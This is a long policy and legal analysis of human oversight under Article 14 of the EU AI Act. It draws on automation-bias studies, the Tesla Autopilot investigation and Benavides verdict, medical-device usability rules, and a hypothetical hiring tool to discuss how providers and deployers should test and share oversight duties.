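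*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors would have caught. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, but it also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

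### The limits of awareness

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why, although a European Parliament opinion had referred to experiments on people trusting AI more than their own judgement. They believe Article 14 may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Their main criticism is that paragraph 4(b) requires awareness of automation bias, when the aim should be fewer mistakes. Psychologists mostly explain the bias as a problem of attention. A lighter workload may reduce it without making anyone more aware of it. At the end of a long day, even a recruiter who knows about the bias may not notice that the system has wrongly rejected a candidate. A provider might nevertheless treat the paragraph as a duty to notify, and put a warning on the login screen.

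The results for the trained doctors and for the warned participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment support this criticism, but they don't prove that awareness is useless. The doctors' trial had no untrained group, so the errors might have been more harmful without the course. In the American hiring experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. They appeared to choose stereotypical candidates less often, by about 13% in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also concerned racial bias, not trust in machines.

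Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when the bias occurs at the deployer. The provider controls the screens and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staff selection, working conditions and much of the training. They argue that deployers share the duty because Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support, which should include help with automation bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, so a deployer could dispute it.

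Laux and Ruschemeier base their argument about the provider on the word "effectively" in Article 14. If oversight has to be effective, a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not enough. This seems right, because paragraph 4 exists to implement the general duty in paragraph 1. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the harmonised standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Too much suspicion of the system can also be harmful. If a recruiter distrusts every score, they may reject people whom the tool rated correctly. The employer then loses good staff, and the rejections may violate the applicants' rights.

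### Ways to reduce over-reliance

First, a provider can change what the overseer sees. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

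The result is promising but imprecise, and it doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. A traffic light can also create a new kind of over-reliance. If the checking models make the same mistake as the main one, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation, and the overseer may look less closely than before. A provider that used this design in a hiring tool would need to test what recruiters do when the light is wrong.

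Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also notes that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to check. For the hiring tool, linking each score to the relevant lines of the CV would probably help more than a paragraph of reasons, because a recruiter could check those lines in seconds.

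Workload limits address heavy caseloads, a cause of over-reliance that no screen design can remove. A provider could specify how many applications one overseer may review in a day and have the tool delay the rest or assign them to someone else. This works only if the employer pays for the extra hours. Otherwise, recruiters will ignore the limit and find ways to get through the queue.

Seeded test cases can show whether the other measures are working. The provider adds fictitious applications with known errors to the normal queue and records how many the overseer catches. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues included a simple version of this test, an unqualified fifth candidate whom the AI never recommended. Participants still chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), and the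 researchers excluded those trials as failures of attention.

For the hiring tool, a seeded case could be a strong applicant with an absurdly low score. The tool would have to keep these applications out of the real selection, and the employer should tell recruiters that some applications are seeded, without saying which. Seeded cases may improve recruiters' attention as well as measure it, because recruiters who know that some errors are deliberate have a reason to look for them.

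### Nominal oversight and false assurance

Without such evidence, a promise of human oversight may reassure people more than it protects them. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing, because companies can use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They draw on the researcher Ben Green, who argued that oversight requirements can legitimise flawed government algorithms and help agencies avoid accountability for the harm these cause.

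*Humanwashing* also cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. That comparison is stricter than Article 14 needs, because for human oversight the comparison with the unsupervised system matters more. A recruiter using a hiring tool might do worse than an excellent recruiter alone and still wrongly reject fewer people than the tool would by itself. The review also found losses mainly where the AI was better than the people, so overseers of a very accurate system may introduce more errors than they remove.

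In a policy brief written before the Act became law, Walter (2023) proposed relying on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The final Act requires oversight to be effective but requires no particular proof that it is.

### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but the hiring tool could pass every item while its overseers approve every rejection without reading it.

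In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count how many bad outputs the overseers detect and check whether they override them correctly. System logs and seeded cases fall between these extremes.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether training, instructions and controls exist | Whether anyone catches errors |
| Review of logs | How long overseers take and how often they override | Whether their decisions were right |
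| Seeded cases in daily work | How many known errors overseers catch | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Controlled experiment | Whether one design leads to better decisions than another | How people behave when nobody is studying them |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. It would be better to base that requirement on risk. A checklist can give a clear result about a hiring tool and still be wrong about its overseers, so a provider should have some behavioural evidence whenever overseers are an important safeguard.

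Logs and seeded cases would also help to prove automation bias in court, which Laux and Ruschemeier identify as a problem. One bad decision rarely proves it, because the recruiter may simply have made a mistake. Repeating the situation as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records such as time stamps. Two years of results from seeded cases would give those psychologists much more evidence.

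Some harms have no agreed right answer to test an overseer's judgment against. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats it as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. A test can measure whether the overseer noticed and investigated the difference, but not whether their conclusion was correct.

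Any test should count unnecessary overrides as well as missed errors. Otherwise, a recruiter who overrode every recommendation would get a perfect score.

### Reproducing the conditions of misuse

Article 14 requires oversight to address risks under foreseeable misuse, so a test in which everyone follows the manual covers only part of the duty. If the misuse is approving the system's recommendations without reading the applications, the test must recreate the conditions that tempt recruiters to do so. It should give them their usual backlog, targets and interruptions, and let them approve a rejection without opening the application if the real tool does. Wilson, Sim and colleagues similarly chose their four-minute limit to give participants about as much time per CV as real recruiters spend.

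Errors in the test should also be about as rare as in normal use. The researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations in both trials with doctors, and in 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment. People who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, so tests like these could overstate how many errors they would catch from a tool that is usually right. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, apparently because better AI led them to make less effort. If so, a provider that improves its model should test its overseers again, even if the interface hasn't changed.

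Tests with realistic error rates take a long time. Suppose the hiring tool gives 5% of applicants a badly wrong score, and reading an application carefully takes three minutes. To see how recruiters handle 30 errors, the provider needs 600 applications and 30 hours of reading. If half of the scores were badly wrong, it would need only 60 applications and three hours. Even 30 errors give only a rough estimate. If recruiters catch 21 of them, or 70%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

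Comparing two designs costs much more. By the usual statistical conventions, a provider needs about 290 errors per design to reliably detect an improvement from 70% to 80%. At a 5% error rate, this means 5,800 applications for each design and 580 hours of reading in total. If recruiters cost 40 euros an hour, their time costs 23,200 euros, and the provider also has to pay researchers to plan and analyse the test. The sample and the cost would probably both be higher, because decisions by the same recruiter tend to resemble each other.

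Members of the public are cheaper to study. Wilson, Sim and colleagues paid each participant $8.65 for about 25 minutes, or roughly $5,000 for the 575 people they recruited. But such participants don't have a backlog, a manager or a career at stake, which are among the pressures that a test of misuse needs to reproduce.

A small provider could compare early designs cheaply, using many planted errors and few participants, and then test only the chosen design with real recruiters and rare errors. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Seeded cases can provide data between tests. At 20 a month, they would yield 240 observations a year and take about 12 hours of recruiters' time.

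## What enforcement has shown in driver assistance and medical devices

No authority has enforced Article 14 of the AI Act, but regulators and courts have dealt with similar problems in cars and medical devices for years. A driver using an assistance system has to watch the road and take over when the system fails, which is much like an overseer's job. A nurse who programs an infusion pump has to notice if the dose is wrong. In both fields, manufacturers have long had to consider how people will misuse a product that needs supervision.

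The American cases below arose under US vehicle safety law and Florida product liability law, not Article 14. Article 14 would not apply directly to the same cars in the EU either, because the AI Act lists the EU's vehicle approval rules in Section B of Annex I. For that section, the Act only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 14 should apply directly to many AI systems in medicine from August 2028, unless the Commission limits it because medical device law already gives equal protection.

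### The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning it steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises it constantly.

In 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an early inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had introduced a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

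The agency opened a new investigation in 2021, after Teslas had crashed into emergency vehicles at the roadside, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022. By then, Fortune (2022) reported, investigators had found that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash. In the crashes captured on video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact.

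NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

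To find out whether the drivers could have reacted, investigators estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. They had enough data for 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these (54%) and for at least ten seconds in 19. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also covers 135 incidents with data on the driver's response. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged.

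NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it, and that this mismatch "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla's system was an outlier compared with other makers' systems. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Other makers generally preferred words like "assist".

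These findings do not show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla learned of crashes automatically mainly when airbags or similar devices went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, so nobody had a reliable crash rate. NHTSA relied instead on how the crashes happened, since attentive drivers would have avoided them. An authority could reason similarly about a hiring tool. The tool can be more accurate than most recruiters and still have defective oversight if recruiters approve its rejections without reading the applications.

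### The recall and the follow-up inquiry

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall that covered 2,031,220 vehicles. Its filing accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy had five parts:

- an optional setting that makes an accidental steering override switch off cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows down noticeably;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads;
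- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a working cabin camera;
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models.

On the day it closed the investigation, the agency opened another inquiry into whether this remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, with no recorded injuries. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla the following month, divides the crashes into the same three types as before.

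| Type of crash | Crashes in the original investigation | Early crashes after the update |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The columns cover periods of very different lengths, so they do not show whether crashes became rarer. To find out, the agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had evaluated the changes with human participants and predicted how many crashes the update would prevent. A provider of a high-risk AI system should be ready to answer similar questions about each of its oversight measures.

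The letter also raised concerns that the new setting for accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road and that drivers could switch it on or off even while driving. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, engineers found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the vehicles (98.8%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures how many cars have the new software, which is much easier to establish than whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision in its follow-up inquiry into whether the remedy is adequate.

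Serious crashes have continued. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The count includes Full Self-Driving, a separate and more capable Tesla system, and is not adjusted for distance driven, so it is poor evidence about the recall's effect.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on such roads. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

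Tesla's system had recorded repeated misuse by this driver. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee had 23 "strikeouts" in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On his last trip, he had already struck out once and was one warning away from a second strikeout. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this road.

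McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, and he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. He also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Knowing the rules evidently did not keep him from relying too much on the system.

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to reject the design claim before trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused because an injury can have several substantial causes and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

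Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, with support from business groups (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026) and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was still pending in summer 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), so the verdict may not stand.

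In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that it had warned the driver clearly and repeatedly, that he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and that he alone was responsible. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Tesla said that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that makers would stop adding such features if they had to pay for that. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla had won an earlier jury trial over a fatal crash. At that trial, Tesla said that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence Autopilot was on.

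Tesla's argument is strongest on causation. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The argument is much weaker on foreseeability, because Tesla had 23 records of the misuse from this driver alone. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany had also found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

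### Four ways to keep a driver engaged

**Steering-wheel sensing.** In 2019, Tesla checked drivers' attention mainly by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a hand applies to the wheel. McGee was reaching for his phone during the last 20 seconds before the crash, yet the car detected his hands on the wheel continuously. Tesla cited this as evidence that he was in control, but it also shows how little the sensor could establish about a driver's attention. The federal investigation found the same weakness in many other crashes.

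A camera can check whether the driver is looking at the road, which is closer to what supervision requires. Tesla said that only four cars used one in 2019 and that the claim it would have helped McGee was speculation. The agency's test with a covered camera suggests that any earlier warnings from the recall require the camera to have a clear view. Neither the investigation nor the pre-trial order contains an estimate of how many crashes cameras would prevent. A camera also can't tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

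**Limiting where the system works.** Carmakers can use "geofencing" to make a driver-assistance system available only on suitable roads. After investigating a fatal Tesla crash from 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not regulate carmakers, recommended that they restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said other makers were already using geofencing. Tesla replied that only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance used geofencing in 2019, a Cadillac that allowed hands-free driving. It added that Autopilot followed lane markings, not maps, and that limiting it would deprive drivers of a safety feature.

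The manual did not keep Autopilot off on McGee's road. A geofence would have, but the recall did not add one. A geofence would not have stopped him from speeding or dropping his phone, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could still have accelerated. Its benefit in this case therefore depends on whether he would have paid more attention without Autopilot, which is plausible but hard to prove.

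Tesla's original lockout lasted until the end of the drive, but McGee could end a drive by briefly stopping at the roadside. The recall's one-week suspension is much harder to evade. Cummings said the suspension would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day. This is an expert's opinion rather than a test result, but McGee's 23 strikeouts were far above the new limit of three or five.

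Tesla defended its choices largely by counting how many other cars had each feature. The agency asked whether Autopilot's checks on the driver were strong enough for what it let the driver do. Article 14 is closer to the agency's approach, since it requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider of a hiring tool that can reject thousands of people at once would have a weak defence if it showed only that its competitors also relied on a warning.

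### International rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets approval requirements for driver assistance systems like Autopilot in the EU and other places that apply it. The United States does not take part in this approval system and lets carmakers certify their own cars.

The regulation requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not. The maker must also guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse and not mislead customers about what the system can do. These requirements address several of the problems found in the American investigation, but an authority checks that they are met before the car goes on sale. The requirements do not guarantee that drivers will stay attentive, so the regulation also requires makers to monitor their systems in use and report to the authorities.

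In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification on driver readiness, which is roughly whether a driver can take over in time. Readiness requires more than having hands on the wheel, because a driver who has just looked up from a phone may need several seconds to understand the traffic. The specification is voluntary, but it gives engineers a common basis for deciding what to measure.

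### Use error and abnormal use in medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, like the AI Act, requires makers to estimate and evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also requires them to reduce the risks of use error. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, separates three ideas:

- **Normal use** follows the instructions, or generally accepted practice if the device has none.
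- **Use error** is something a user does, or fails to do, that produces a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected.
- **Abnormal use** is a deliberate violation of normal use that the maker cannot control by any further reasonable change to the user interface.

A use error can happen during normal use. For example, a nurse following the instructions may try to set an infusion pump to 10 millilitres an hour but enter 100. The standard avoids the term "user error" because the device may be the cause, for instance if its keypad makes an extra zero easy to miss.

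Deliberate misuse counts as abnormal only if the maker has no further reasonable way to control it through the interface. McGee's habit of parking briefly to get Autopilot back was deliberate, but Tesla later introduced a longer suspension that would counter it. A device maker in the same position could hardly have dismissed his behaviour as abnormal use. The same applies to a recruiter who rejects applications without reading them, because the provider of the hiring tool can slow the recruiter down or send some of the rejections to a colleague. A recruiter who copies names from the screen by hand and rejects everyone else by email comes closer to abnormal use.

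The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, and makers recalled pumps 87 times in the same period. The FDA attributed many of the problems to poor design, including confusing interfaces, and in 2010 it began asking makers for more evidence before sale.

### Testing with representative users

Under IEC 62366-1, a maker first describes who will use the device, where, and for what. It then identifies the use errors that could cause harm and the situations in which they might happen. During development, the maker runs formative evaluations, small tests of early designs that reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix. It then runs a summative evaluation of the final interface to check whether people can use it safely.

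Test participants should resemble the real users. For a pump, this could mean nurses from several kinds of ward, with no more training than usual, working amid realistic noise and interruptions. The testers record errors and near misses without helping, and afterwards ask the participants what they were thinking. If a nurse enters the right dose only after two wrong attempts, that counts as a problem even though the nurse completed the task.

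FDA guidance recommends testing a device with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. This is enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If one nurse in ten makes a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 nurses makes it is about 79% (1 − 0.9^15). If one in a hundred makes it, the chance is about 14%. Makers therefore use these tests mainly to find out why errors happen and whether a different design would prevent them, rather than to estimate how often they will happen.

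### What applies to decision-support software

The provider of a hiring tool could adopt the method used for medical devices with few changes. It would test experienced recruiters and temporary staff as separate groups, give them realistic applications and watch where they misread a score or can't find the override button. Such a test is better at finding misunderstandings than complacency. An hour in a laboratory would probably not have revealed McGee's pattern of misuse, which developed over three months. The provider therefore also needs to keep records from real use and act on them. For example, if a recruiter has already triggered the alert for unread rejections 23 times, the next one should have a different consequence.

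The analysis of how long hazards were visible would also be useful. When the provider learns of a wrongful rejection, it can check how long the recruiter had the application open and whether the error was visible on the screen. If the recruiter spent four seconds on it, they probably skipped the review. If they spent three minutes on it and the error was in plain view, over-reliance is more likely. If the error was on a page they had no reason to open, the provider should change the interface.

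Errors are much harder to find in hiring than in driver assistance. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often video, yet Tesla did not learn of every crash on Autopilot. Applicants rarely find out that they were wrongly rejected, so the provider has to look for these errors itself instead of waiting for reports.

Measures of attention transfer less well from driving to recruitment. Opening an application is weak evidence that a recruiter is paying attention, just as a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is. An eye-tracking camera would show whether the recruiter looked at the page but not whether they thought about it, and many employees would find it intrusive. Planted errors measure the recruiter's judgment more directly, and a provider can use them safely, which a carmaker can't do on a public road.

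Drivers have a stronger reason to pay attention than recruiters using a hiring tool, because drivers may die in a crash, while recruiters lose almost nothing when the tool rejects the wrong person. If many drivers still stop watching the road, a provider shouldn't expect recruiters to be more careful. But a recruiter rarely has to decide within seconds, so a one-day hold or a second reviewer is often better than trying to keep one person alert.

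## How responsibility is shared between provider and deployer

Suppose a provider first sells its hiring tool in January 2028, a month after the high-risk rules begin to apply to it. In March, an employer with 4,000 applications connects the tool to its own email software, which sends a rejection to everyone ranked below the top 200. Many of the 3,800 rejected applicants scored low because they had taken time off to care for relatives, and most of these applicants were women. The employer has broken the AI Act by misusing the tool, and the provider may also have broken it in January by selling the tool as it was designed.

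### What the provider has to disclose

Article 13 requires instructions for use that disclose the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. The instructions must also explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs, which are the system's automatic records of its operation.

The instruction "Do not automate rejections" would not be enough, because it forbids the misuse without disclosing the risk. The provider should add that about 5% of applicants get a badly wrong score, and that nobody will correct these errors if software rejects people by rank. If the provider knows the tool lowers scores for gaps in employment, it should include that in the instructions too.

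### What the deployer has to do

According to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, the provider supplies the basic oversight tools and the deployer assigns people to use them. Those people need authority as well as competence. For the hiring tool, this means the overseer can hold back a batch of rejections even if the head of recruitment wants the posts filled by Friday.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the instructions. Circulating the manual is therefore not enough. This employer should also have stopped its IT department from connecting the email software. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

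Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend the system and warn the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that use "in accordance with the instructions" may present a risk. Read literally, this doesn't cover a deployer that is ignoring the instructions. The gap matters little for suspension, because the duty to follow the instructions already requires the deployer to stop the misuse. It matters more for the warning, because the deployer could stop without telling anyone, unless the harm amounts to a serious incident.

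### Why the deployer's breach does not excuse the provider

The law forbids the employer to automate rejections and also requires the provider to design for the possibility that employers will do so anyway. These duties are compatible because they concern different conduct at different times. If an inspector had examined the tool in February and found no safeguard against automated rejections except a prohibition in the manual, the provider would already have been in breach, even though no employer had yet misused the tool.

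| | Employer follows the instructions | Employer automates rejections |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider took adequate measures against automation** | Neither is in breach | Only the employer is in breach |
| **Provider only prohibited automation** | Only the provider is in breach | Both are in breach |

The table assumes that the provider could reasonably have done more than prohibit automation, for example by holding rejections for a day and alerting an overseer. If the provider took both measures and the employer got round them, the provider has a good defence, because the residual risk only has to be acceptable.

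(A deployer can also become a provider itself, for example by changing the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.)

### How experience reaches the provider

After the sale, the provider has to find out how people use the tool. Article 72, reprinted in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers*, requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 14, so the provider should monitor whether overseers can still intervene, as well as whether the rankings are accurate.

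If the hiring tool runs on the provider's own servers, the provider probably holds the best evidence. Its logs may show 3,800 rejections in one second, and the provider would struggle to explain why it never checked them. If the tool runs on the employer's computers, the provider depends on what the employer passes on. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough, because the employer could lawfully have deleted the record by the time an applicant complains after eight months.

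Rejected applicants can also supply evidence. Article 26 requires the employer to tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, reprinted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. To answer honestly, the employer would have to say that software rejected the applicant for ranking 2,611th, which would reveal the misuse. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

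The Commission was going to prescribe a template for providers' monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, instead requires it to issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring tools. Because the template is voluntary, a provider can tailor its plan to its product, but it could also leave out any monitoring for misuse.

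### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits the last category to large-scale, significant interference with those rights. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of gender or ethnicity. The tool in the carers' case penalises career gaps and not gender itself, so the case is less direct, but 3,800 automatic rejections that fall mainly on women could well qualify.

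Under the draft guidance, the employer has 24 hours after discovering the pattern to inform the provider, and if the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's duties. Otherwise, the provider must report the incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

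The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who fixes an applicant-scoring system overnight and overwrites the old logs may protect future applicants but destroy evidence about earlier decisions. It would be safer to stop the automatic rejections first, save a copy of the system and its logs, and tell the authorities before changing the scoring.

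An employer that misused the tool has a reason not to report the misuse, since doing so would mean admitting to it. The Act offsets this a little, because when authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the employer cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself.

Sources differ on when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for the product safety systems in Section A of Annex I. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting, and still lists the incident guidance as a draft. The earlier date matches the text of the Omnibus, which postponed only parts of Chapter III, because both articles are in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules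 that make a system high-risk, so in practice there is probably nothing to report until the later dates.

### How one report can make a misuse foreseeable

In the earlier example, employers rank their own staff to choose whom to make redundant. We assume here that no competent provider would have predicted this in January 2028. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, so a trade union could easily be the first to object. On 1 June, a union writes to the provider about one of these employers.

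A single letter reporting misuse may be mistaken, so the provider can check it before redesigning anything. If the report is accurate, the provider has to reassess the system's risks, as it does for any misuse it learns of after the sale. It should also update the instructions and send them to existing customers, who will not reread the manual unprompted.

In September, a second employer does the same thing, and the tool selects mostly older employees. By then, the provider can no longer call the employer's behaviour unforeseeable.

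The change also affects incident reporting. The draft guidance treats an AI system as the cause of an incident only when the incident results from intended use or foreseeable misuse, and it excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use". On that reading, the provider might not have to report discrimination at the first employer but would have to report it at the second.

The draft guidance excludes unexpected misuse from incident reporting, so an authority is least likely to hear about a new misuse the first time it happens, when a report would be most useful. The provider also makes the initial judgement about whether a misuse was unexpected, and has an interest in saying that it was. The Act's definition of a serious incident contains no such exclusion, and the guidance will not be binding even when it is final. A provider in doubt should therefore report, especially since the Act allows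 an incomplete initial report. The Commission could fix this by asking providers to report an unexpected misuse the first time it causes serious harm.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess the risks of a high-risk system before they first use it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit scoring and insurance systems. A city council that buys the hiring tool would have to carry out this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

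Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system "in line with its intended purpose", who is likely to be affected, how human oversight will work and what happens if a risk materialises. It doesn't mention misuse. The assessment covers misuse only indirectly, because the deployer must take into account the information the provider supplied under Article 13. If the provider's instructions omit automatic rejection, the council's assessment may omit it too.

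The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a draft questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1), which leaves no natural place for a separate question about misuse. The consultation is open until 15 January 2027, so there is still time to propose one. It could cover which instructions staff are most likely to ignore when they are busy and who would notice, which the council knows better than the provider does.

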